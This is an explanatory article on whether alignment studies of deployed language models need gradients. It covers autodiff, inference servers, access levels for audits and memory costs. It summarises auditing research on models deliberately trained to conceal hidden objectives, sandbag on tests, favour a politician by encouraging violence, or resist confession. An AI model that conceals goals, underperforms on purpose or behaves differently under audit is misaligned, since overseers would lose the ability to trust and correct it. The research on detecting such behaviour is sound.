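# Gradient access for alignment research on deployed language models

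## What a gradient is and how a language model is served

Gradient access is the ability to obtain gradients from a language model. A gradient is a list of rates, each giving how fast one output number changes when a single input, internal value or weight changes slightly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, use gradients to find the parts of a model responsible for an answer, search for prompts that break its safeguards, and trace behaviour back to training data. Developers compute gradients at every step of training, but the systems that answer users do not compute them, and researchers outside the developing company often see only the model's text output. Who can carry out a study therefore depends largely on whether it needs gradients, and from which model.

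### From tokens to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the phrase "thanks for all the" as the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number identifies one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token inside the model. In Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights used as an example in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms), each embedding has 4,096 entries.

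The embeddings then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. In attention, the current token has a query vector, and every earlier token has a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query, the more the corresponding value contributes to the current position. Any number or vector that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

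After the last layer, one more matrix (the unembedding) turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Researchers usually prefer the logarithm of the probability, because the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have log-probabilities of about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02. The full computation from input tokens to logits is called a forward pass. The weights, meaning the entries of the embedding table and of all the matrices in the layers, stay fixed throughout.

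### A gradient worked in numbers

A function with two inputs is enough to show what a gradient is. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses

y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 (in radians). The three terms come to 0.693, 10 and +0.959, so y = 11.652. The gradient at this point is the pair (5.5, 1.716). The 5.5 means that raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y by about 0.055. The rate is only reliable nearby. Doubling x₁ from 2 to 4 would add 11 if the rate held all the way, and the true increase is 10.69. That is a small error for a very smooth function, and a language model gives no guarantee of being so well behaved.

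We can get both rates at once by splitting the formula into steps, then working from the output towards the inputs. The steps are a = ln(x₁), b = x₁x₂, c = sin(x₂), and y = a + b − c.

1. y changes at rate 1 with respect to a, 1 with respect to b, and −1 with respect to c.
2. x₁ affects y by two routes. Through a, the rate is 1/x₁ = 0.5. Through b, it is x₂ = 5. The sum is 5.5.
3. x₂ also has two routes. Through b, the rate is x₁ = 2. Through c, it is cos(5) = 0.284 times the −1 from step 1. The sum is 1.716.

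This is the chain rule, which multiplies the rates along each route and then adds the products. Applying it from one output number back through a whole model is called the backward pass, or backpropagation. Steps 2 and 3 used the values of x₁ and x₂, and in a deep model the same calculation uses activations from every layer. The forward pass must therefore come first, and its intermediate values must be kept in memory or recomputed.

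A backward pass computes the rates for all inputs together, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the function once. According to the survey, that multiple is typically two to three and always below six. The alternative is to nudge each input in turn and rerun the function, which takes at least one extra run per input. In the survey's benchmark with 50 inputs, computing the gradient backwards took about twice as long as evaluating the function once, while nudging took nearly 29 times as long as one evaluation. Nudging is infeasible with billions of weights, so training relies on the backward pass.

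A backward pass starts from one output number. When there are many outputs and inputs, the rates form a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each output and a column for each input. One backward pass gives one row. It can also give a weighted sum of rows, because a weighted sum of the outputs is a single number (*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). Computing the full table takes as many passes as there are outputs. Some methods use the full table. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at an earlier layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. For a model as wide as Qwen3-8B, that would be about 17 million rates per layer.

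Most studies avoid this by choosing one number in advance. Someone studying refusals might use the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" for the first token of the reply. The choice matters because a different number has a different gradient.

### Inputs, activations and weights

Once the output number is fixed, there remains the question of what to differentiate it with respect to. A language model offers three targets.

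- The gradient with respect to the input embeddings answers questions about the prompt, such as which tokens the output depends on and which replacements would shift it.
- The gradient with respect to activations answers questions about location: which layers, positions or components inside the model the output depends on.
- The gradient with respect to the weights answers questions about learning, such as how a training step would change the output and which training examples pushed the model towards it.

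The first target is the embeddings because tokens can't change by small amounts. Token 4001 is a different word from token 4000, and nothing lies between them. An embedding can change by any amount, but most of the resulting values don't correspond to any token, so a search for better prompts has to convert its results back to real tokens.

The three gradients also differ in size. For Qwen3-8B and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the gradient with respect to the residual stream at one layer has about 34 million entries, while the gradient with respect to the weights has about eight billion, whatever the length of the prompt. A single backward pass can produce all three, but a service could return the smaller ones and withhold the weight gradient.

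### How a server answers a user

Companies that offer a model to the public run it on an inference server, software such as vLLM or SGLang that runs forward passes for many users at high speed. The server answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, and each new token requires another forward pass.

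Attention at the newest position needs the keys and values of every earlier token. The server stores these in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token, so during decode only the newest token has to go through the layers. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) notes that the cache for a request grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes how a server can also reuse the stored history between turns of a conversation and run prefill only on what the user has just added.

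Prefill is usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory because, as Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, the server has to read all the weights to compute one token. Servers compensate by running many users' requests through the model in the same pass. At the end of the pass, vLLM computes output scores only at the final position of each sequence and samples the next token from them. It keeps the keys and values for the next step but discards most other activations, which is one of several reasons why this kind of server does not offer a backward pass.

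Prefill is the more convenient phase for research. Researchers can feed text the model has already written back in as a prompt, and the server computes activations at every position without generating anything. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes doing this with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (weights). Goodfire's modified version of SGLang recorded activations at 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. At that speed, ten machines can process three billion tokens in about six hours, using only forward passes.

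### The deployed model, copies and substitutes

The deployed model is the exact combination of weights, number format and serving software that answers users. One model name can therefore refer to different deployed models. For example, vLLM supports the model Inkling in both BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, and NVFP4, which uses roughly four. Rounding weights to four bits changes the activations and can change the output.

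A copy is the same weights loaded in software that can run a backward pass, such as the Transformers library. Anyone can make a copy of a model with public weights, but only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with the weights, can copy a closed model. A copy can still differ slightly from the original. Schmitt-Ulms warns of bugs caused by small mismatches between the activations that Transformers and vLLM compute for the same model. A gradient from a copy is good evidence about the deployed model to the extent that someone has checked that the two match.

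A substitute model is one that a researcher studies in place of a deployed model they cannot access. It has different weights and usually different training data, so applying a result to the deployed model requires a separate argument that the two work alike in the relevant respect.

### Activations without gradients

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and security. Black-box access gives a researcher only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). White-box access gives the full internals, including gradients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set the standard definitions of these terms for AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed scheme on them in *Expanding External Access To Frontier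 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The two papers agree on black-box and white-box access but differ on grey-box access.

| What the researcher gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of output tokens | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Activations | Grey-box by definition, but the methods that use them appear only under stronger access | Grey-box to observe, white-box to view and change in full |
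| Fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Gradients | White-box | White-box |

The line between grey-box and white-box access is unclear for activations. Casper and colleagues give activations as an example of grey-box information, but their summary of techniques marks interpretability work on a model's internal mechanisms as impossible with grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues list reading activations under grey-box access, but also group "activations, gradients, and logits" as one item under white-box access. Both classifications are adequate for describing how much an auditor can see, but they are too coarse for planning a particular study, because activations and gradients come from different computations.

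A forward pass always produces activations, so providing them is mostly a problem of moving data. The amount of data can be large. Schmitt-Ulms puts the activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B, for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, at 268 megabytes. vLLM has had a built-in way to export activations for prompt tokens since version 0.18. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) presents a plug-in for reading and changing a served model's internal states, and Goodfire used its modified server to steer Kimi K2 Thinking by adjusting activations while the model was reasoning. None of this involves a backward pass. Gradients require one, along with the memory to support it, so they need different software. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, offers gradients as well as activations and parameters, but it exists for experiments on models with public weights.

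A provider can grant access to activations without granting access to gradients. Inference-only access means any arrangement that allows forward passes but no backward pass. If it lets a researcher both read and change activations, the researcher can in principle estimate a gradient by changing each activation slightly and measuring the effect on the output. For Qwen3-8B, this takes 4,096 extra forward passes for one token position at one layer, whereas a single backward pass covers every position and layer. Inference-only access is enough for questions that don't require so many measurements. But a provider could fulfil an agreement to give an auditor "access to model internals" and still rule out every method that depends on a backward pass. Conversely, a study that only reads activations doesn't need full white-box access, and asking for it raises avoidable security objections.

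## Deciding whether a research question needs gradients

Many alignment studies don't need a backward pass, so an agreement that rules it out only limits the studies that do. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless programming question. A researcher can check whether a vector that earlier work linked to refusals is active with one forward pass. Finding which of the model's thousands of components produced the refusal is possible with forward passes, but much faster with a gradient. Finding which training examples led to the refusal requires gradients with respect to the weights.

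### A procedure in four questions

Answering these in order settles most cases.

1. Does the study ask how an output would change if something else changed? If it only asks what the model does, or what its activations contain, forward passes are enough. This covers studies that train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from stored activations. Training a probe takes gradients, but they stop at the probe and never run through the language model.
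2. Does the study concern the weights? Questions about what training did to a model, or what further training would do, need weight gradients. The researcher doesn't have to see them, because a provider can run the training and give access to the result.
3. How many possible changes are there? A researcher who can name a few in advance can make each one and rerun the model. A search over thousands calls for a backward pass.
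4. Does the gradient have to come from the deployed model? Often a copy can supply a shortlist, which the researcher then tests on the deployed model with forward passes. With a closed model, either the developer computes the gradients or the study moves to a substitute model and settles for weaker conclusions.

### What a backward pass saves

Let y be the chosen output number and d the number of entries in an activation vector. Nudging entry i by a small amount ε gives an estimate of its rate:

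rate for entry i ≈ (y with entry i raised by ε − y unchanged) / ε

Each entry of the gradient needs its own forward pass, and all of them share the unchanged pass. The full gradient therefore takes d + 1 forward passes, while one backward pass gives all d entries.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model used in several of the studies below, has a residual stream 8,192 entries wide. Estimating the gradient at one token position in one layer by nudging each entry in turn therefore takes 8,193 forward passes, including one without a nudge. Computing the gradient directly takes about as much compute as three forward passes, or roughly 2,700 times less. At a tenth of a second per pass, the estimate takes 14 minutes, which is tolerable for one prompt, but 500 prompts take almost five days. Covering all 80 layers at that position takes 655,361 passes, or 18 hours per prompt, while a single backward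 pass still gives the gradient for every layer. Reusing the key-value cache makes each pass faster but doesn't reduce the number of passes. Nudging in random directions reduces the number but makes the estimate noisier.

If the researcher already has candidate directions to test, the number of passes depends on how many candidates there are and not on d. Ten candidate directions take 11 passes, whether the vector has 50 entries or 8,192. With one or two candidates, forward passes take no more compute than a gradient. They also give better evidence, because the researcher can make the change at full size and measure its real effect. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation with its value from another run and measuring the change in the output.

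Forward passes are also better for measuring how one change affects many outputs. One run with a small change gives a new score for every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the original scores and dividing by the size of the change approximates one column of the Jacobian, whereas a backward pass from a single output gives one row.

### Ten research questions

The table applies the procedure to ten common questions. "Needed once" means that researchers need gradients to build a tool but only forward passes to use it.

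| Research question | Gradients through the model | What answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does the model mislead users on ordinary requests? | Not needed | Prompts and a count of the answers |
| Is a named concept, such as deception, present in the activations? | Not needed | A probe on stored activations |
| Does adding a given vector change the model's behaviour? | Not needed | Steering: one run with the vector, one without |
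| Which of 20 named components caused this answer? | Not needed | Activation patching, one run per component |
| Which of all the components caused this answer? | Merely cheaper | Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from a backward pass |
| Which words in the prompt decided the answer? | Merely cheaper | The gradient with respect to the embeddings, or one run per replaced word |
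| What is an early layer preparing the model to say? | Needed once | The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely later words |
| Which vector steers most strongly towards a concept? | Needed once | An average of gradients over contrasting examples |
| Which training text shaped this answer? | Necessary | Influence functions, which compare weight gradients |
| Is a capability hidden? | Necessary if prompting fails | Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations |

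Some of these labels depend on scale. Patching every layer of a small model for one prompt takes an afternoon, but for a very large model and ten thousand prompts, the work saved by a "merely cheaper" gradient method can determine whether the study happens. Both "needed once" rows have gradient-free alternatives worth trying first. For training text, one alternative is reading through the training data for suspicious passages, which requires only the data. Retraining the model without the suspect passage would be a more direct test than influence functions, but it also uses gradients.

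### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss any failure outside their guesses. Testing can therefore find failures but can't rule them out. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match the computation that produced its answers.

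One proposed example of what access to a model's internals adds is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to users. An auditor might worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user was talking, that would be stronger evidence against this pandering than any set of even-handed replies. The logic is sound, but a capable model almost certainly represents a political view that the user has just stated, so a classifier would rarely fail to tell them apart. The test also needs only activations, not gradients.

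Casper and colleagues' argument is generally hard to use as a case for gradients alone, because they argue jointly for activations, gradients, fine-tuning, and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning training data, code and documentation. The benefits they attribute specifically to gradients are mostly faster and stronger searches for the inputs on which a model behaves worst. The rest of their case could be entirely right without giving an auditor a reason to ask for gradients.

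In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model determines how the system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They conclude that auditors need, at a minimum, the ability to query it. Queries test the system's behavior directly, without requiring auditors to inspect its internals. Auditors can also reuse the same tests when the developer changes the architecture.

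Cen and Alur argue that how much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim under test. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the auditor chooses a presumption (say, that the system complies with the law), fixes a tolerable rate of false alarms, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of hiring software that compare selection rates between groups. Auditors can estimate these rates from queries, so they may not need stronger access. Cen and Alur concede that queries may not be enough to explain an individual decision or show a developer how to fix a fault, and they cite Casper and colleagues on this point.

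The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. Black-box testing is good at measuring rates over a known population of inputs but poor at ruling out rare failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. Thirty clean answers therefore rule out failure rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%. This bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't help with failures whose trigger the sample never includes.

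Black-box results can misrepresent a language model that behaves differently under test, and researchers have built many such models on purpose since 2024. Cen and Alur's strongest claim is that black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. They argue that human recruiters can hide their preferences during an audit, whereas software runs the same way whether or not it is being audited. That was a fair description of most hiring software in 2024.

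### What uncovered hidden behaviour

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence and other extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of those that nearly met it. Five prompting techniques, with 30 answers each per model, never exposed the behaviour to an auditor who didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew the triggering condition. When the auditor knew the name, the best result was 17%.

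This supports the first half of Casper and colleagues' argument. But the remedy that worked was access to training data. A language model that rated samples of the training conversations picked out the poisoned ones, though less precisely when poisoned conversations made up only about 3% of the data. Lamerton and Roger did not test gradients or activations.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never recovered the objective under realistic conditions, while methods using sparse autoencoders could. A sparse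 autoencoder breaks activations from forward passes into a large set of features, many of which a person can label. The result is therefore evidence for the value of access to the model's internals, but not for gradients in particular.

AuditBench turned the game into a benchmark with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigates each model with ordinary chat plus one extra tool, then submits ten guesses. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue.

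The tools that used internals did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. In one case, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often failed to act on useful evidence. A stronger agent might get more from the same tools.

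These tools read activations or steer with them, and none runs a backward pass through the target model. AuditBench is therefore evidence that activations often add little to well-organised prompting, but it doesn't test whether gradients would help.

Fine-tuning has a clearer record, though a mixed one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked auditors to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning they performed below their ability on tests. Two of the five were. In the first phase, the auditors could use neither training nor gradients, and after 160 hours they had classified one model correctly. They were then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 hours they classified two correctly. Training exposed a sandbagging model they had recommended for deployment, but they also lost confidence in their correct judgment that the other one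 was sandbagging. The extra time makes it hard to say how much of the small gain came from training.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) later distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one by how readily they learned related behaviour, but it does not compare this test with other methods in a realistic audit. Both studies used gradients only within training runs, so an auditor could have obtained the same results by having the provider run the training.

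### A direct test of gradients

Gains that seem to come from looking inside a model can come from questioning it better. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate these two sources. They trained 720 small models to apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten listed attributes. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third explained it falsely, and a third gave no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict further decisions.

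When the models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanations worked best, at 81.8% accuracy. For the other models, the results were as follows.

| Extra information | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 74.9% |
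| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activations to show which words they point towards. Relevance patching is a modified backward pass. The gains in accuracy are modest, since the 90% intervals are about two points either way. The gain in naming the right attributes was larger. When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100, against 61.6 for the agent with no tool.

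Zhong and colleagues also found that gradient scores depended heavily on whether an attribute was part of the rule, while logit-lens scores depended mostly on which attribute it was. This makes sense because a model has to represent the car's colour to read the prompt at all, and activations alone don't reveal whether the colour affects the decision. But a tool that used a gradient could still fail, as the sparse-autoencoder row shows.

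This result is the best evidence that gradients add something activations don't, but it doesn't show that gradients are necessary. The agents received ten random cases and could not choose their own. An auditor who could choose cases could change each of the ten attributes in turn and compare the output scores, which takes 11 forward passes per case. The advantage of gradients would matter much more in a real audit, where the auditor isn't given a list of ten candidates. It is unknown whether the result carries over to that setting or to models with more than two billion parameters.

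The test models were also flawed. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of them had lost much of their ability to chat and reason normally. After gentler retraining, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most, so the original benchmark may have understated how well it works. Wang and colleagues also tested an auditing agent on their own suite of 163 models with planted medical biases, giving it the Jacobian lens, sparse autoencoders or steering. All three helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

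Fitting a tool with gradients does not always improve results. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts short rules that imitate text classifiers. Rules built with the Jacobian lens, which is fitted with gradients, matched 89.9% of the classifiers' decisions on average across four tasks. Rules built with the logit lens, which needs no gradients, matched 90.8%, and those built with sparse autoencoders matched 91.7%.

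### Detecting a concept and changing it

Whether gradients help also depends on what the researcher wants to do with a concept. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared gradients with activations on 15 tasks and ten models of up to nine billion parameters. One task used sentences that could continue with "she" or "he" to study the concept of gender. For each sentence, they took the difference in either activations or gradients between the two continuations, then averaged these differences into a single vector.

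They used each vector to detect the concept in new text and to make the model more or less likely to produce it. Activations were best for detection and gradients were best for intervention. Steering with a vector built from activation gradients had about twice the effect of steering with one built from activations. The comparison limited how far steering could harm the model's general performance, so the larger effect wasn't simply due to stronger steering. Most of the advantage depended on being able to pick the best layer.

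Timing is part of the explanation. The two versions of a sentence are identical until the word "she" or "he", and so are their activations. The activation method therefore has to measure the difference after the word has appeared, which is too late to influence the choice of word. A gradient can be taken one position earlier because it describes what would make "she" more likely there. To check how much this mattered, Drechsel and Herbold selected sparse-autoencoder features from the earlier position. The effect of steering rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

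Researchers who monitor a deployed model for a known concept can therefore start with activations, without gradients. Researchers who want to change behaviour have a reason to compute gradients once, on a copy, and then steer the deployed model with the resulting vector. Drechsel and Herbold measured only the effect on the next token, so researchers interested in whole answers would also have to test the vector on those, using forward passes.

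## Why an inference server does not compute gradients

vLLM and SGLang can't compute gradients as they stand. When a study needs a gradient from the deployed model itself, the inference server would be the natural place to compute it, because it already holds the right weights in the right number format. Some of the obstacles are settings, others are missing code that nobody has needed to write, and a few are overheads that better software wouldn't remove.

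| Feature of the server | Kind of obstacle | What a backward pass would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference mode | Setting | Recording each operation |
| CUDA graphs | Setting | Launching operations one by one |
| Chunked prefill | Setting | Processing the prompt in one piece |
| Fused kernels | Missing code | A backward version of each kernel |
| Low-precision weights | Missing code | Converting weights back to 16 bits during the pass |
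| In-place cache writes | Missing code | Separate storage for one request's keys and values |
| Splitting across GPUs | Missing code | The reverse of each exchange between GPUs |
| Continuous batching | Real cost | GPUs reserved for one request |
| Expert routing | Real cost, on a copy too | Treating the chosen experts as fixed |
| Token sampling | Real cost, on a copy too | Scoring text that already exists |

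### Settings

Both servers are built on PyTorch, a general neural network library whose gradient engine is called autograd. During the forward pass, autograd records operations in a computational graph, which the backward pass then follows in reverse (Red Hat, 2026). Without that record, the backward pass cannot compute gradients.

vLLM runs both the model and the token sampler in PyTorch's inference mode, which PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* describes as an extreme version of no-grad mode. Neither mode records the operations needed to compute gradients, but inference mode is faster and puts more restrictions on how a program can use the results. SGLang has an environment variable that turns on inference mode, which is off by default. Turning off inference mode isn't enough to make gradients available if the server still runs in no-grad mode.

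PyTorch can't add the record of operations after the forward pass. In an example from the PyTorch forum thread *torch.no_grad vs torch.inference_mode*, asking for gradients on a value created in inference mode produces an error. Copying the value avoids the error, but the copy has no history, so a backward pass would stop there. A plug-in that returns a server's activations therefore can't simply return their gradients as well.

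A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU instructions that the server replays at every step, which saves the time of launching each instruction separately. It is unrelated to autograd's graph. During a replay, the Python code that autograd would follow doesn't run. vLLM's `enforce_eager` option skips the recording, and AWS documents a switch for one kind of CUDA graph in SGLang. Turning CUDA graphs off mainly slows down decode. A backward pass on existing text needs only prefill, so it loses little speed.

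With chunked prefill, the server cuts a long prompt into pieces and runs a separate forward pass on each. Later pieces use the cached keys and values of earlier ones. A gradient recorded only during the last piece would therefore miss everything the earlier tokens contributed through the cache. Setting the chunk size above the prompt's length avoids the problem but increases peak memory use. Reusing a stored conversation history causes the same problem, so a researcher would have to turn that off too and run the whole text again.

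### Missing code

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. Servers use fused kernels, which combine several operations without writing the intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. PyTorch can differentiate its own operations automatically but not a custom kernel, so someone has to write the kernel's backward version.

Writing the missing backward passes is a modest job. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (November 2025) describes how engineers took vLLM's fused feedforward and normalisation operations into the training framework TorchTitan, wrote backward passes for them in plain PyTorch, and trained Qwen3 1.7B with reinforcement learning. The run took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one, but the aim was for the trainer and the server to agree to the last bit, which is far stricter than getting a usable gradient.

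*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) took this further by using a single model definition for vLLM and the training framework Megatron. On a 35-billion-parameter model, exact agreement between the two added about 25% to the time of each training step. The backward pass still ran only in the trainer. The server generated the text, and the trainer repeated the forward pass on it with recording switched on. Even after matching the two programs operation by operation, the engineers saw no reason to add a backward pass to the server, presumably because the trainer already had one.

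Low-precision weights don't rule out computing gradients with respect to activations. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so it can't change slightly, but these gradients treat the weights as fixed multipliers. Software can convert each layer's weights back to 16 bits just before using them, as fine-tuning tools already do with four-bit models. A server that also rounds activations is a harder case. The rounding function is flat between jumps, so an exact gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to treat the function's slope as one, which gives a useful gradient, but of a slightly smoothed version of the model.

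An inference server writes new keys and values in place, into cache memory that it set aside at startup. In-place writes can overwrite values that a later gradient needs, so PyTorch keeps a version counter on every tensor to detect such changes. To support a backward pass, a server would have to store the keys and values of the request being differentiated where later requests can't overwrite them.

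Large models also don't fit on one GPU. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix, and the GPUs add up their partial results at fixed points in each layer. The backward pass must send the gradient to every GPU wherever the forward pass added results, and must add the GPUs' gradients together wherever the forward pass gave them all the same vector. Without that addition, the result includes only one GPU's share of the effect. Training frameworks have these backward exchanges, but servers don't need them. Jiang points out that training and serving also call for different ways of splitting a model, since training needs memory for activations, gradients and optimiser state, while serving needs it for the key-value cache.

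### Costs that better code would not remove

With continuous batching, requests join and leave the server's shared forward passes at any time. During prefill, SGLang lays the tokens of unrelated requests end to end in one long row, as Goodfire describes. Each token attends only to tokens in its own request, so a gradient from one user's answer contains nothing from another user's prompt. But recording the forward pass to compute that gradient would save activations for the whole row, and everyone else would wait while the backward pass ran. Reserving some GPUs for the researcher avoids these problems, but those GPUs then stop serving users, and the request runs in a different batch from the one it would have shared. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how a change of batch can slightly alter an output.

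The other two costs come from the model and the way it generates text, and they follow the weights onto any copy.

Many large models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, are mixtures of experts. Each such layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and sends each token to the best few. The layer's output is

output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts i

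where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. A gradient covers small changes in g and E for the chosen experts. It doesn't cover a change in which experts the router chooses, because that happens in a jump. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny nudge can have a large effect that the gradient doesn't show at all. A researcher can check for this by making the change at full size in a forward pass and looking at whether the choice of experts moved.

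A second problem, which code can fix, is that a copy's router may break a near-tie differently from the server's. The copy's gradient would then describe experts that the deployed model didn't use. Zixuan Wang (2026) describes a remedy from reinforcement learning called routing replay, in which the server records the experts chosen for each token and the trainer reuses those choices. vLLM's output object has a field for the chosen experts, so they are worth requesting from a provider.

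Sampling is also discrete, so no gradient passes through the draw of a token. This doesn't matter for most studies, because the researcher feeds a finished answer back in as a prompt and differentiates the log-probability of that fixed text, which changes smoothly. To support this, the server would need to compute scores at every position in the answer, not only the last.

Questions about what the model tends to write are more expensive. Suppose a classifier gives each answer a score for deceptiveness, and a researcher wants to know how the expected score changes with an activation. The rate is

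rate of the expected score = average over sampled answers of (score × gradient of the answer's log-probability)

This is correct on average, but individual answers vary so much that a reliable estimate may take hundreds of samples, each with its own backward pass.

### How much memory a backward pass takes

Most of the extra memory goes on activations kept for the backward pass. The standard estimate for training is 34 bytes for each token, layer and unit of width, of which attention accounts for 11, the feedforward network for 19 and normalisation for 4. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, like Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes

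34 × 80 × 8,192 × 4,096 ≈ 91 billion bytes, or 91 GB.

The estimate is for a generic transformer, and Llama's type of feedforward network would make it somewhat higher. It also assumes an attention kernel that recomputes attention scores during the backward pass. Storing a 16-bit score for every pair of tokens, for each of the 64 attention heads in each of Llama's 80 layers, would add another 172 GB.

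Recomputation cuts the total sharply. The software saves only the vector that enters each layer, at two bytes per number, for a total of 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 4,096 bytes, or 5.4 GB. During the backward pass, it reruns the layers in reverse order, each from its saved input, and discards each layer's activations after using them. The layer in progress needs about 1.1 GB of working space. The reruns add up to one extra forward pass through the model.

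The key-value cache for the same prompt is even smaller, at 1.3 GB. Llama 3.3 70B shares keys and values between attention heads, so each layer stores only 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries per token, at two bytes each.

Freezing the weights, which means not computing their gradients, saves memory too. In a matrix multiplication y = Wx, the rate at which y changes with x depends only on W, which is already in memory, while the rate at which y changes with W depends on x. Without the weight gradient, the software doesn't have to keep x for this step. Inputs to weight matrices make up 14 of the 34 bytes, although the memory-saving attention kernel still needs 2 of those for its own backward pass. Another 2 bytes are for dropout, which randomly switches off activations during some training runs and isn't used when studying a finished model. That leaves 20 bytes, or 54 GB.

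| What the machine stores | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations, as in training | 91 GB | 2.9 TB |
| All activations needed with frozen weights | 54 GB | 1.7 TB |
| Layer inputs only, with recomputation | 5.4 GB | 172 GB |
| Key-value cache | 1.3 GB | 43 GB |

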